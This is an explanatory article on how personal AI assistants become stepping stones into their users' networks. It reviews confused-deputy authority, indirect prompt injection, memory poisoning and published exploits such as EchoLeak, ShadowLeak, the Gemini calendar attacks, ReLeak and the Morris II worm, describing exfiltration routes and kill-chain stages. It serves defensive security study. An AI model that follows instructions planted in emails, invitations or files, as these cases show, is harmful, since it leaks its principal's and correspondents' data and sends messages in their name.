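# Personal AI assistants as stepping stones into their users' networks

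## What a personal assistant holds and why attackers want it

A personal AI assistant is a program, built around a large language model, that uses one person's accounts to read, write and act for that person. It can search a mailbox, answer messages, arrange meetings, open files and fill in forms on websites, often while its user is doing something else. The person or organisation it acts for is its principal. Because the assistant works through the principal's own accounts, other people and computers treat its messages and requests as the principal's. This makes it attractive to an attacker whose real target may be someone else. Security specialists call a compromised system a stepping stone when an attacker uses it to reach other systems that trust it.

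### One request, followed through

Suppose Ana has such an assistant, and Ben, a supplier, emails her to ask for a meeting next week. Ana tells the assistant to reply and book the meeting.

The model starts with the vendor's standing instructions and Ana's one-sentence request. Ana has the right to give orders and the vendor has the right to set limits. The model has not yet accessed any accounts.

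To read the email, the assistant needs a connector, which links it to an outside service such as mail or a calendar. When Ana set up the connector, she signed in to her mail provider and approved the connection. The provider then issued an access token, a digital credential that lets software use an account without the password. Each token permits a certain set of actions, called its scope. xAI's *Gmail & Google Calendar*, a guide for users of the Grok assistant, describes two connectors with separate sign-ins. The Gmail connector is read-only at first, but the user's organisation can later enable writing and sending. The model need not hold the token itself. In Grok Bot, an always-on agent xAI launched in August 2026, a separate server keeps the tokens and the model sends requests to that server, according to xAI's *Use the computer and apps*. Either way, the mail provider checks only that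 the token is valid and covers the action, and cannot see why the assistant requested the message.

The model's input now contains both Ana's sentence and Ben's email. The assistant fetched the email using Ana's authority, but Ben, or somebody using his address, wrote it. If it quotes an earlier exchange, several other people wrote parts of it too. Ana's calendar also mixes her text with other people's, since many entries began as invitations whose titles and descriptions outsiders wrote.

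The assistant may also consult its memory, the notes it keeps between conversations. OpenAI tells ChatGPT users that, with Memory switched on, eligible information from connected Google apps may help to personalise the service. So a note that Ana prefers mornings might come from Ana, or the assistant might have drawn it from somebody's email, and the note may not show which. *Sleeper Channels and Provenance Gates* (May 2026) traces an illustrative scenario, not an actual incident, through an agent's design. An outsider emails a harmless-looking tip that includes a web address, and the agent summarises the email into a stored note. Days later the owner asks the agent to set up the thing from that email. The agent does so using the outsider's web address, and the software records the whole action as the owner's order.

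Last, the model writes a reply, the mail connector sends it from Ana's address, and the calendar connector creates an event and invites Ben. Ben sees Ana's name on the reply, though anything in the model's input could have influenced its wording. The assistant used Ana's authority every time it accessed her accounts, but the text that guided it came from the vendor, Ana, Ben and anyone else who had managed to get text into her mailbox or calendar.

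### Why a stranger's text can steer the model

In indirect prompt injection, an attacker puts instructions in content that the assistant will read, and the assistant follows them as if its user had given them. Greshake, Endres and colleagues introduced the idea in *Not what you've signed up for* (2023), when most people assumed that the attacker would be the one typing to the model. They showed it working against Microsoft's Bing Chat, code-completion tools and applications they had built on GPT-4. Text hidden from human visitors to a web page could affect Bing Chat when it read the page. Email has one advantage over a web page for an attacker, they noted, because the attacker can send it instead of waiting for someone to visit.

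Those systems are old now, so a 2023 demonstration is weak evidence of how often a current model would fall for the same attack. But the underlying reason the attack worked has persisted. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025 by David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, explains it by comparison with an older flaw. In SQL injection, an attacker types a database command into a field on a website, such as the name field, and the database runs it. Programmers can prevent this completely by sending the command and the user's data to the database separately, so that the database never treats the data as a command.

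A language model has no such separation. It takes in one long run of text and predicts what comes next, one token (a word or fragment of a word) at a time. Ana's request and Ben's email are both part of that text. In David C's example, a recruiter asks a model to score a CV in which the candidate has hidden a line telling the model to approve it. Developers train models to prioritise the principal's instructions, and they mark outside text as such. David C thinks these measures impose a distinction that the technology itself lacks, and that it is "very possible" nobody will ever fully eliminate the problem. That still leaves plenty of room to make it rarer.

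Vendors' documents are broadly consistent with this. xAI's *Approvals, security, and privacy* tells Grok Bot users that text in an email or on a web page does not count as their request when the system reviews an action. But the guide describes the reviewer as model-based, so applying this rule depends on another model's reading of the situation. The guide also advises users to limit the Bot's privileges.

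### The confused deputy

Computer security had a name for the general problem long before language models. *The Confused Deputy*, a 1988 paper by the systems architect Norm Hardy, tells a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare had a compiler, a program that turns source code into something a computer can run. The compiler recorded usage statistics in a system directory, so the company gave it permission to write files there. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the debugging output wiped out the billing information.

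Hardy looked for the mistake in the code and could not find one. The compiler could not block all writes outside the user's own directory, because people had good reasons to send output elsewhere. Nor could it block writes to the system directory, since some users might have legitimate access to it. Blocking only the billing file would have left the other sensitive files exposed, and somebody would have had to extend the ban to each new one. The code was correct when its programmers wrote it but became wrong when the company added the extra permission.

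He attributed the problem to the compiler having authority from both the user who ran it and the company, with no way to indicate which it was using for a given file. A confused deputy is a program like this one, tricked into using its own authority for someone who lacks it.

Ana's assistant is in the same position. Ben cannot search her mailbox, but the assistant can. If something in Ben's email induces the assistant to search it and send him the results, the mail provider will allow the search because the assistant's token is valid. Hardy's point about timing also applies when users add connectors one at a time. If the assistant can only summarise Ana's mail, a hostile message can do little more than make the summary misleading. Once the assistant is connected to a service that sends messages, any email it reads could induce it to send something, even though the part that reads mail has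 not changed.

The compiler and the assistant both have ambient authority, meaning permission that applies to everything a program does, whichever request prompted the action. *Confused Deputy*, a set of University of Texas at Austin lecture slides on Hardy's case, attributes the loss of the billing file to ambient authority. Meta's developer documentation warns of the same problem in current products, where an AI agent can do whatever the granted scopes allow, "including in response to malicious instructions hidden in tool outputs".

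Hardy's colleagues first tried letting the compiler choose explicitly between its two authorities, but some programs needed more than two. Hardy came to prefer capabilities, objects that each identify a file and carry the permission to use it. The user gives the compiler a capability for the output file, and the compiler writes to that, so it has no chance to apply the company's permission to the user's choice of file. David C accepts the comparison with language models up to a point, but argues that engineers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, whereas a language model is "inherently confusable", so its designers should assume that an attacker might get direct use of every tool the model can call.

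### What a captured assistant is good for

The most obvious use of an assistant to an attacker is as a source of information, much of it about other people. A mailbox contains messages that others wrote in confidence, and a calendar shows who is meeting whom, and where. Ana let an assistant read all this without her correspondents' agreement. Greshake and colleagues listed surveillance and financial gain among the likely motives for attacking assistants that read email.

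Such information can leak without an attacker. In October 2026, the bank balances and spending of a chief executive, Shane Mac, appeared in his company's Slack, the workplace chat service, after he had connected Grok Bot to his bank account. *Grok Bot leaks CEO's bank data across company Slack* (Ancell, 2026) attributes the leak to several agents sharing one cloud computer. xAI warns that all of a user's Bots share files and signed-in browser sessions, and that separate screens are not separate security boundaries. The leak was an accident, so it doesn't show how easily an outsider could have caused it, but it does show that the same set of agents could reach both private finances and a company channel.

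An attacker can also use the assistant to send messages from someone the recipients trust. Grok Bot's Slack connector posts as the user who connected it, with no separate bot name, and can post wherever that user can. Its Gmail connector sends from the user's own mailbox. A fraudulent payment request sent this way comes from the right address and may be a reply in a weeks-old conversation, so the usual advice to check the sender's address would not catch it. The assistant can also consult earlier messages for names, amounts and tone. Greshake and colleagues foresaw models acting as "automated social engineers", but they argued that this was plausible and did not measure how many more recipients would act on such a message than on ordinary phishing.

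An assistant can also give attackers a route to other people's assistants and to employers. If Ben has an assistant too, it will read Ana's reply, and an instruction planted in that reply has the same chance of working on Ben's assistant as the first email had on Ana's. Greshake and colleagues pointed out in 2023 that an injection could spread from user to user in this way, like a computer worm, through email programs that can both read and send. Shared workplace agents offer a more direct route. With Grok Bot's Team Bots, the apps, secrets and files that the owner adds work in every teammate's chat, so a Bot that one person set up can become a path into material that several people rely on.

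These uses require different abilities. To extract information, an attacker needs an assistant that can read it and some channel for getting it out. Impersonation requires the ability to send or post. Using the assistant as a bridge requires either that ability or a place where the assistant can leave text for others, such as a shared document. Removing the ability to send therefore removes much of the danger to other people, but the mailbox remains a valuable target.

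### How this differs from a stolen password

A thief with Ana's password still has to sign in, which may trigger a second check, such as a code sent to her phone, or an alert about an unfamiliar device. An attacker who steers her assistant doesn't have to sign in, because the assistant's requests already carry a valid token. They also come from its usual servers, so they look normal to the mail provider.

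Hiding passwords from the model is worth doing, but it solves only part of the problem. Since 2 December 2026, OpenAI's "dots", assistants inside ChatGPT that keep working between chats, have been able to sign in to websites with a user's saved logins. Xcelcor's *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you* (2026) reports that the user approves the login, and that the model does not see the password when the login comes from the password manager 1Password. The dot then stays signed in until the session expires or the user clears it. An attacker who can steer the dot during that time doesn't need the password. According to Xcelcor, OpenAI acknowledges that its protections against hidden instructions on web pages reduce the risk but don't remove it.

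An assistant can also weaken the second step of a login. When a website emails a one-time code, Grok Bot can read it from a connected Gmail or Outlook account. This is convenient, but it gives the assistant access to both the user's mailbox and the codes that prove the user's identity to other services.

A stolen password usually opens one account, or several if the owner has reused it. An assistant may have access to mail, calendar, files and workplace chat, and can move information between them. Changing a stolen password will generally shut out the thief, but it won't remove a malicious note already saved in the assistant's memory. If the user reconnects the same assistant with the same permissions, an attacker can also try the same attack again with another email.

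In other respects the password thief is better off, because they can see the account directly and do anything its owner can. An attacker working through an assistant has to get a model to follow their instructions, may not see the result, and may need Ana's approval. The connector can also limit what the attacker does. xAI notes, for example, that a connected app cannot raise the user's access or change sharing. The attacker therefore has less control, and less predictable control, but may only need to send an email to get in.

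### The kinds of product in late 2026

Self-hosted assistants run on a computer that the user controls. The best known is OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people talk to through ordinary messaging apps. It can access whatever its owner allows, which can include the machine's files and command line as well as mail and chat accounts. As of September 2026, OpenClaw was popular among programmers but not yet widely used, according to the Oman Observer's *Meta rolls out AI agent that can send emails and book travel* (2026). Owners of such agents are largely responsible for their own security. In one incident that involved no attacker, an OpenClaw agent deleted data belonging to Summer Yue, who works at Meta, after she gave it access to her email. Yue described the incident publicly, and Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* recounts it.

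Consumer assistants run on the vendor's servers. Meta announced Muse in September 2026, initially for the United States, with a free tier. Each user gets a private virtual machine (a simulated computer in Meta's data centre) with its own browser, and a separate control system decides which actions may go ahead. SiliconANGLE reports that Muse needs connections to email, calendar, financial, health and smart-home apps to do its work, though users can grant read-only access. Grok Bot also has a cloud computer with a browser, files and a command line, which keeps working when the user's laptop is closed. It can connect to many services, including Gmail, Google Calendar, Google Drive, Slack and payment services, and can use its browser to sign in to sites that have no connector.

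Workplace assistants draw on an organisation's systems. Microsoft 365 Copilot works with the mail, chats, meetings and documents that the employee's own account can open, so if an employee has access to too many files, the assistant does too. Grok Bot has also entered this market. *Introducing Grok Bot 1.0* (2026), published under the company's newer name, SpaceXSI, announced Bots that teams can share and bring into Slack, Microsoft Teams and video calls. Other products give the assistant its own account. Anthropic advises administrators who connect its Claude assistant to Google for a shared channel to create a dedicated Google account for it. That account can open only the folders and calendars that people share with it, but anyone in the channel can ask Claude to read them.

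## Published exploits against assistant integrations

Since 2023, security researchers have published dozens of attacks on AI products that read text from outsiders. Most are demonstrations, in which the researchers attacked the product themselves and told the vendor before publishing the details. Criminals have also started hiding instructions for assistants in phishing emails, but there is far less evidence that these instructions have worked.

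### Seven stages of an attack

Security analysts often describe a break-in as a kill chain, a series of steps that a defender has several chances to interrupt. Brodt, Feldman and colleagues (2026), in *The Promptware Kill Chain*, apply the idea to prompt injection. They argue that the planted text has come to resemble malicious software, which gets in at one point and then works towards a goal with whatever permissions it finds. They call such text promptware and divide its work into seven stages:

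1. Initial access. The attacker gets instructions into the model's input, for instance by sending an email or a calendar invitation.
2. Privilege escalation. The instructions induce the model to do something that its training or its vendor's rules tell it to refuse. The assistant already has the technical ability, so what the attacker gains is the model's compliance.
3. Reconnaissance. The model searches on the attacker's behalf for files, tools and accounts within its reach. In ordinary hacking this usually comes before the break-in.
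4. Persistence. The instructions outlast a single exchange. An email left in a mailbox persists weakly, since it has an effect only when the assistant happens to retrieve it. A note in the assistant's own memory can affect every later conversation.
5. Command and control. The assistant keeps fetching new instructions from the attacker, who can change the goal along the way. This requires persistence and a connection to the internet.
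6. Lateral movement. The attack spreads to other apps, devices or people.
7. Actions on objective. The attacker gets the stolen data, the fraudulent message, the payment or whatever else the attack was for.

Attackers can skip or merge stages. Brodt and colleagues reviewed thirty-six studies and incidents from February 2023 to January 2026 and found none that reached more than five stages. Only two included command and control through the prompt itself. The attacks grew longer over time. None of the three from 2023 reached four stages, while fifteen of the twenty-one from 2025 and January 2026 did. (The paper is inconsistent about how many did so over the whole period, giving 15, 21 and 22 in different places.) But nearly all of these were researchers' demonstrations on products that were gaining new abilities, so the trend is weak evidence of what criminals were doing.

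The number of stages is also a poor guide to harm. An attack that finds one confidential contract and sends it out may need only three stages, while a five-stage attack might only switch off the lights. The stages are more useful for working out where somebody could have stopped an attack.

### EchoLeak

Before Microsoft 365 Copilot answers an employee's question, it searches the employee's email, files and Teams chats and includes whatever seems relevant in the model's input, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. People outside the organisation cannot put questions to Copilot, but they can send an employee email that Copilot can then search.

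In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security found a zero-click exploit against Microsoft 365 Copilot, which they named EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711), and reported it to Microsoft. They made it public on 11 June, after Microsoft had fixed the flaw, according to SiliconANGLE's *Aim Security details first known AI zero-click exploit targeting Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2025).

*Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) is the finders' own account of the exploit. The attacker sends the employee an email, which stays in the mailbox. When the employee later asks Copilot about an ordinary work matter, Copilot may retrieve the email along with genuine documents. The model then follows the instructions planted in the email, picks out sensitive material from its input and puts it in the address of an image in its answer. When the employee's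 browser tries to load the image, the request sends the material to the attacker.

Security researchers call this a zero-click attack because the victim does not have to open the email or click on anything in it. The victim does have to ask Copilot about something close enough to the email's apparent subject for Copilot to retrieve the email. Ravia's team found ways to make this more likely, but an attacker still could not choose when the victim would ask.

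Three of Microsoft's safeguards failed. A classifier, a program trained to recognise injected instructions, let the email through, which Ravia attributes partly to a shortage of good training examples. A filter that removed outside links from Copilot's answers missed links written in certain ways. Finally, the browser loaded images only from a list of approved sites, but one of the Microsoft services on that list would forward requests to an outside server. Lists of approved sites can also go out of date. Brodt and colleagues recount ForcedLeak, a 2025 attack on Salesforce's Agentforce, in which researchers showed that an attacker could spend $5 on an expired domain that was still on the approved list and have customer records sent there.

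EchoLeak used the employee's read permissions. The attack could expose the conversation with Copilot, anything Copilot had fetched from the organisation's files and messages, and details loaded in advance, such as the user's name. Ravia proposes the term "LLM scope violation" for cases where text from an untrusted source gets a model to use trusted data without the user's consent. He compares this to an unprivileged program using a privileged one to reach protected material, which closely resembles what happened to Hardy's compiler.

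Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers, as TechRadar's *Microsoft Copilot targeted in first "zero-click" attack on an AI agent* reports, so customers had nothing to install. Ravia reports that no administrator setting would have prevented the attack and that Microsoft confirmed it affected no customers. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes the case in its full title as the first "real-world" exploit of its kind, meaning that it worked on a product in everyday use. The attack it studies was carried out by researchers, not criminals.

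Brodt and colleagues attribute four stages to EchoLeak: initial access, privilege escalation, persistence and theft. The claims of persistence and escalation are debatable. The persistence was an email left in a mailbox. The escalation was Copilot's normal mixing of outside email with internal documents, and it isn't clear that the attack had to overcome any refusal by the model.

### Calendar invitations and Gemini

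EchoLeak only extracted information. Two months later, in August 2025, Ben Nassi, Stav Cohen and Or Yair published *Invitation Is All You Need*, in which they used Google's Gemini assistant to operate other apps and household devices.

Researchers attacked Gemini through calendar invitations with instructions in their text, which can usually be sent to anyone whose email address is known. When the user asked about upcoming events, Gemini read the invitation along with the rest of the calendar. The researchers demonstrated fourteen attacks, some of which began with emails or shared documents instead. In the most striking ones, they got Gemini to control home devices, such as internet-connected windows and the heating, and to start a Zoom call that streamed video of the user.

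Some assistants defend against this by settling on a plan from the user's request before reading any outside text, so that the text cannot add new actions. Brodt and colleagues describe how delayed invocation, the method used in the Gemini study, gets around this defence. The planted text sets a condition for a later action, which the assistant takes when the user next says something ordinary that meets it. By then the assistant is responding to its user again, so the action looks like part of the user's request. The scenario in *Sleeper Channels and Provenance Gates* involves the same weakness, but with days instead of moments between the reading and the action.

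The user therefore had to ask about the calendar and then keep talking, neither of which would seem risky. The authority came from the apps and devices the user had linked to the assistant. The assistant connected an invitation to a heating system, two things that would normally be unrelated.

Nassi and colleagues told Google before they published, and Google added protections, including requests for confirmation before sensitive actions. Nobody has reported a victim. The researchers had rated 73% of the threats they analysed as high or critical, and they judged that protections could bring the risk down to medium or lower. That judgement was their own rating, not a count of how many attacks would still succeed.

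Brodt and colleagues score the study at five stages, adding lateral movement to the four they give EchoLeak. Nassi also co-wrote the kill chain, so he helped score his own work. The attack moved from the calendar to other apps on the same person's phone, but it did not reach anyone else's account.

After Google's repair, attackers could still use calendar invitations against another Google product. In December 2025 another group of researchers published GeminiJack, an attack on Gemini Enterprise, the version of Gemini for organisations. An attacker could set off a leak of company data just by sharing a document or a calendar invitation with an employee.

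### ShadowLeak

ChatGPT's Deep Research feature spends several minutes gathering material on a question from the web and connected accounts, then writes a report. In September 2025, the security company Radware published ShadowLeak, an attack that targeted Deep Research when it was connected to a user's Gmail.

The attack began, like EchoLeak, with an email containing instructions that a human reader would not see. When the user asked Deep Research to go through recent mail, the agent read the attacker's email, took personal details from another message in the mailbox and sent them to the attacker by opening a web address that contained them. The user did not have to open the email, but did have to start a research task that covered it. The agent used the Gmail connector's permission to read mail and its own general ability to visit websites.

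Where the leak happened matters most to anyone responsible for an organisation's security. EchoLeak needed the employee's browser to load an image, so the employer had a chance of noticing the request. In ShadowLeak, the request went out from OpenAI's servers without passing through the user's computer or the employer's network, so monitoring either would have shown nothing unusual.

Radware reported the ShadowLeak flaw in June 2025, and OpenAI had fixed it by early August. Neither company reported any victims. Brodt and colleagues do not score ShadowLeak, but by the rules they apply to EchoLeak, it reached the same four stages. The escalation stage is easier to defend for ShadowLeak than for EchoLeak, because the planted text was written to overcome the agent's resistance to sending personal details to an unknown site.

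Radware published another attack on ChatGPT, ZombieAgent, in January 2026. It could start from an email or file that the user received. According to Brodt and colleagues, it reached five stages by writing to the assistant's memory and copying itself onwards.

### Reprompt and SearchLeak

The Reprompt attack, discovered by researchers at the security company Varonis, placed a prompt in the address of a link to Microsoft's Copilot. When someone clicked the link, Copilot opened with that person already signed in and acted on the attacker's prompt. Many defences depend on marking text that comes from outside, and they would be of little use here because the prompt arrived by the same route as the user's own requests.

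Copilot then went back to the attacker's server repeatedly for further instructions, so the attacker could decide what to ask for after seeing earlier answers. *Reprompt* (Taler, 2026) describes this as a chain that evaded detection. The attack was one of only two in Brodt and colleagues' collection to achieve command and control through prompts alone. They divide it into five stages: initial access, escalation, persistence within the session, command and control, and theft.

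Researchers obtained the target's name, location and details of specific events from the Copilot chat history, according to Ars Technica's *A single click mounted a covert, multistage attack against Copilot* (2026). The attack required one click from the victim, which some people would not have made, and it kept running after the user closed the chat.

Reprompt worked on Copilot Personal, the consumer version of Copilot. The Next Web reports that Varonis reported the flaw to Microsoft in August 2025 and that Microsoft patched it in January 2026, about five months later. There are no reports that anyone used it against real victims. Ars Technica calls the people behind it "hackers", but explains that they were Varonis's researchers.

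In June 2026 the same company published SearchLeak, which used a similar single click against Microsoft 365 Copilot. The extra protections in the enterprise search feature did not stop it. Microsoft rated the flaw critical, although it scored only 6.5 on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, the standard ten-point severity scale. Flaws score lower on this scale if the victim has to do something. That is reasonable for comparing flaws, but an organisation with thousands of employees should probably assume that somebody will click.

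### ReLeak

On 3 December 2026, a team at the security company Cato Networks published three more zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot, under the name ReLeak. The work largely revisited the team's earlier research on EchoLeak, which it had found at Aim Security, a company Cato bought in September 2025. *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026), the team's own account, includes the words "One Year After EchoLeak" in its full title.

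All three attacks started with an email that the victim did not need to open. When the victim later asked Copilot an ordinary work question, Copilot retrieved the email and followed the instructions in it, using the employee's access to confidential material. The attacks differed in how the data got out, which Faisal (2026), in *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief*, sets out:

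- Images (CVE-2026-124115). Copilot put confidential information in the address of an image. Microsoft's Bing service fetched the image and so passed the information to an outside server.
- Saved files (CVE-2026-124132). Copilot created an Office document or a PDF with a link that contained the information. The data left when Microsoft's own background software processed the file.
- Code (CVE-2026-78501). Copilot can write and run small programs in a sandbox, an isolated environment that is supposed to have no network connection. The researchers got round the isolation and sent data straight out. Microsoft rated this flaw critical, with a severity score of 8.6.

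Cato reported the flaws between 29 July and 20 August. Microsoft patched the code route on 17 September, the file route on 11 November and the image route on 15 November, nearly three months after the last report. It fixed the flaws on its own servers, so customers did not have to do anything.

ReLeak was a research demonstration by Cato's researchers, who told Microsoft privately and published after the last patch. Some of the coverage could suggest otherwise. The headline of Fadilpašić's *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot* (2026), on TechRadar, also describes a "new ReLeak campaign" that "looks to steal data from victims", and in security reporting a campaign normally means a series of attacks by criminals or spies. Cato knows of no use of the flaws against real victims, according to both Faisal and AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on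 Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026). Faisal's article also attributes a statement that no customers were affected to Microsoft, but only in the introduction, so it is safer to treat this as Cato's finding.

Cato's assurance is weaker than the one for EchoLeak. Microsoft runs the servers and can look for signs of past attacks, while an outside security company mostly knows what it has seen or heard from its own customers. Cato also sells protection for AI systems, as Aim did, so it has a commercial reason to make such flaws sound alarming. That motive is no reason to doubt the flaws existed, since Microsoft patched them.

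More than a year after EchoLeak became public, the same kind of attack still worked. Simon Willison, the programmer who named prompt injection, has observed that an assistant can leak data if it takes in untrusted text, has access to sensitive data and can communicate with the outside. Any useful mail assistant meets the first two conditions. Microsoft had tried to prevent the third, but Copilot had since gained the ability to display images, save files and run code, and each of these could be used to send data out. Microsoft's patches blocked those three routes. Cato complained that Copilot still could not reliably tell an outsider's text from a legitimate instruction, and that "too little progress has been made" on this underlying problem.

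Each ReLeak attack also reached four stages under the rules Brodt and colleagues used for EchoLeak. None of the three needed to move to another account, since the employee's access already covered the material the attacker wanted.

### From the user to other people

Most of these attacks stole from the person whose assistant they compromised. They would also have exposed messages from that person's correspondents, but the attackers did not use the assistant to contact those people. Lateral movement of any kind appears in eleven of the thirty-six cases that Brodt and colleagues collected, and in several of those it stayed on one device.

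IdentityMesh, a demonstration from August 2025, targeted Comet, Perplexity's web browser with a built-in assistant. Users are normally signed in to several sites at once, and the assistant can work in all of them. The researchers planted instructions in an issue on GitHub, a site where programmers share code and report faults. When the assistant read the issue, it took information from the user's Gmail and could send phishing messages. The two sites were not linked, and neither had been broken into. Because the assistant had access to both, an outsider who could write on one gained some control over the other.

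A few researchers have also built injections that copy themselves from one person's assistant to the next. These, like IdentityMesh, were demonstrations.

### What criminals have tried

On 7 October 2026, the email security vendor Barracuda reported a phishing campaign whose emails also contained hidden instructions for the recipient's AI assistant. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a sample that looked like an ordinary internal message. The same mailbox appeared as sender and recipient, and the email came from a public-sector domain, which helped it get past filters that judge a message by the sender's reputation.

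The email gave the human reader a password-protected attachment and the password to open it. Password protection makes an attachment harder for security software to inspect, and opening this one would lead to stolen login details or malicious software. The hidden text was there in case the reader overlooked the email. It could induce an assistant summarising the inbox to describe the email as legitimate or urgent, and so send the reader back to it.

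This use of injection is much less ambitious than EchoLeak and requires far less of the assistant. The assistant only has to write a misleading summary, which it can do with read-only access and without sending anything or getting past a link filter. The attacker exploits people's trust in their own assistants, since someone who would be wary of a stranger's email may be less wary when the assistant lists it among the day's urgent tasks.

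It is unknown whether the attack worked. Barracuda did not give the size of the campaign, and Mascellino's report does not mention any assistant that followed the instructions or any recipient who was deceived by the result. Barracuda gave other examples that it described as real, including an invoice email with a hidden request that the assistant add a false task to change a supplier's payment details. There is no figure for losses from these either. The report is good evidence that criminals are trying this, but it shows almost nothing about how often they succeed.

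Attackers were already attempting prompt injection by email in July 2025, when Barracuda's *Threat Spotlight* (2025) reported malicious prompts inside harmless-looking emails. The number of attempts is easy to overestimate, because phishing emails often contain hidden text that has nothing to do with assistants. Barracuda's *Technique developed to evade traditional spam filters seen in over a million* (2026) describes retail-themed scams whose hidden text was meant to get past spam filters, so those million emails should not be counted as prompt injections.

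IT Brew describes a similar trick: phishers hid an Adidas newsletter or an entire romance novel in an email in tiny type, hoping that an AI spam filter would judge the email harmless. Wescott told the outlet about seeing "a few dozen" distinct cases in one week, but had not seen the trick work.

TechNadu's *Gmail Hidden Prompts Suggest Attackers Attempt AI Prompt Injection* describes a phishing email with hidden prompts that seemed to be aimed at the AI tools security teams use to sort suspicious messages. The prompts might have delayed such a tool or led it to misjudge the email. The researcher who analysed the email could not be certain what the attacker had intended, and allowed that the text might be meaningless padding or a deliberate false trail.

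Darktrace's *Comment les attaques par injection de prompt transmises par email peuvent cibler* (May 2026) counts a handful of confirmed victims for prompt injection as a whole. Darktrace also sells email security, so it would have had little reason to understate the figure. Brodt and colleagues list one case with a definite financial loss, in which a person persuaded an AI agent called Freysa to hand over $47,000 in cryptocurrency in November 2024. But Freysa was a public game that invited people to try this, and the winner typed to the agent directly, so the case is weak evidence about the danger from email.

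The list may be so short for at least two reasons. Criminals may not need the technique yet, since ordinary phishing works on people who have no assistant, and an attack like EchoLeak takes skilled work that a vendor can undo with one patch. Some attacks may also have succeeded without anyone noticing. Ravia's team could stop Copilot from citing the malicious email as a source, and ShadowLeak left no trace on the victim's network. Both explanations are probably partly true. The lack of known victims gives someone deciding whether to connect an assistant to a mailbox reason to doubt that these attacks are common, but it doesn't prove they are rare.

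### The cases side by side

The stage counts for EchoLeak, the Gemini study and Reprompt are Brodt and colleagues' own. Those for ShadowLeak and ReLeak follow the same rules.

| Case | Way in | Authority borrowed | What the attacker got | What the user had to do | Repair | Known victims | Stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak, June 2025 | Email | Employee's read access | Data in Copilot's input | Ask Copilot a related question | Microsoft, on its servers | None, according to Microsoft | 4 |
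| Gemini invitations, August 2025 | Calendar invitation | Linked apps and home devices | Control of devices, video of the user | Ask about the calendar, then keep talking | Google added confirmations and other protections | None reported | 5 |
| ShadowLeak, September 2025 | Email | Gmail read access, web browsing | Personal details from mail | Start a research task on the mailbox | OpenAI, on its servers | None reported | 4 |
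| Reprompt, January 2026 | Link | Signed-in Copilot session | Name, location, chat details | Click once | Microsoft patch | None reported | 5 |
| ReLeak, December 2026 | Email | Employee's read access, Copilot's image, file and code features | Confidential work data | Ask Copilot an ordinary question | Three Microsoft patches, on its servers | None known to Cato | 4 |
| Phishing reported by Barracuda, October 2026 | Email | The assistant's role in summarising mail | Possibly a misleading summary | Trust the summary and open the attachment | No single flaw to repair | Unknown | Unknown |

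## How a compromise spreads from one assistant to another

Most of the attacks described so far ended with the person whose assistant the attacker steered. For a compromise to move on from Ana's assistant to Ben's, four things have to happen in turn:

1. Ana's assistant takes in hostile text, for instance from an email.
2. It keeps the text, in its memory or in a store of messages that it searches.
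3. It puts the text into something that Ana sends or shares.
4. Ben's assistant reads the result and treats the text as Ana's assistant did.

The spread stops if any of these fails, though by then the attacker may already have Ana's data. The copy that reaches Ben also has to contain both what the attacker wants done and the instruction to pass it on. Assistants summarise and reword what they read, so the instruction to pass it on often gets lost. Ben's assistant may then pick up a false belief from Ana's without infecting anyone else's.

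A worm is a program that copies itself from computer to computer. An ordinary worm has to break into each new machine, but an AI worm can skip that step because Ana's assistant already has permission to write to Ben, and Ben's assistant has permission to read what she sends.

### Morris II

The researchers Stav Cohen, Ron Bitton and Ben Nassi announced one of the first AI worms in March 2024. They named it Morris II after a 99-line program that disabled a tenth of the internet in 1988, according to Dark Reading's *Zero-Click GenAI Worm Spreads Malware, Poisoning Models*. Cohen and Nassi later worked on the calendar attacks against Gemini.

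The three researchers attacked an email system they had built themselves, not a commercial product. Its assistants ran on GPT-4 or Gemini Pro. Each assistant stored its user's incoming mail in a database and searched it when writing, much as Copilot searches an employee's mailbox. They tested the system with 2,000 messages from 20 employees of Enron, the energy company whose internal email became public after its collapse.

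Schneier on Security's *LLM Prompt Injection Worm* quotes Nassi on how the worm spread. The attacker's email entered one assistant's database. When the assistant later retrieved it to answer a query, the planted text got the model to include private details from other messages in its answer. Once the user sent that answer to someone new, the recipient's assistant stored it, and the process could start again. Each reply carried the worm and disclosed the stolen details to the recipient. In a second version, the planted text was inside an image, and the assistant forwarded the message to other people.

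*Here Comes the AI Worm*, which Cohen, Bitton and Nassi presented at the CCS security conference in 2025, also proposed a detector called the Virtual Donkey. In their tests, it caught every worm and wrongly flagged 1.5% of harmless messages. Because almost all mail is harmless, even a low error rate can produce many false alarms. If one message in 10,000 carried a worm, the detector would raise about 150 false alarms for each worm it caught.

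Morris II showed that all four steps could work together, but it is weak evidence about today's products because the models are old and the researchers designed the assistants to store every incoming message automatically.

### Assistants linked only by files

Later researchers passed self-copying text between agents through the agents' own channels, including direct messages, group chats, configuration files and shared memory. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (September 2026), by researchers from the University of Cambridge, the German security centre CISPA and two other organisations, tested assistants that had no such channel.

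The team created 36 simulated workflows. Half were set at work (in customer support, software engineering and healthcare operations) and half in private life. Each involved 3 to 12 people over 10 to 20 time steps. Every person had an assistant running on OpenClaw, with private files and memory that no other assistant could open. The assistants acted only when their own users asked them to read, write or edit something. Ana's assistant could therefore affect Ben's only by writing the planted text into a file that Ben later asked his own assistant to read.

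At the start, one file contained planted text and everything else was clean. The attacker's aim varied between workflows: some aims were trivial, such as convincing assistants that their users preferred Coca-Cola, while others involved repeatedly running software of the attacker's choice. The researchers counted an assistant as infected if its memory held the attacker's aim. They ran each workflow twice with each of four models, using the same model for every assistant in a run.

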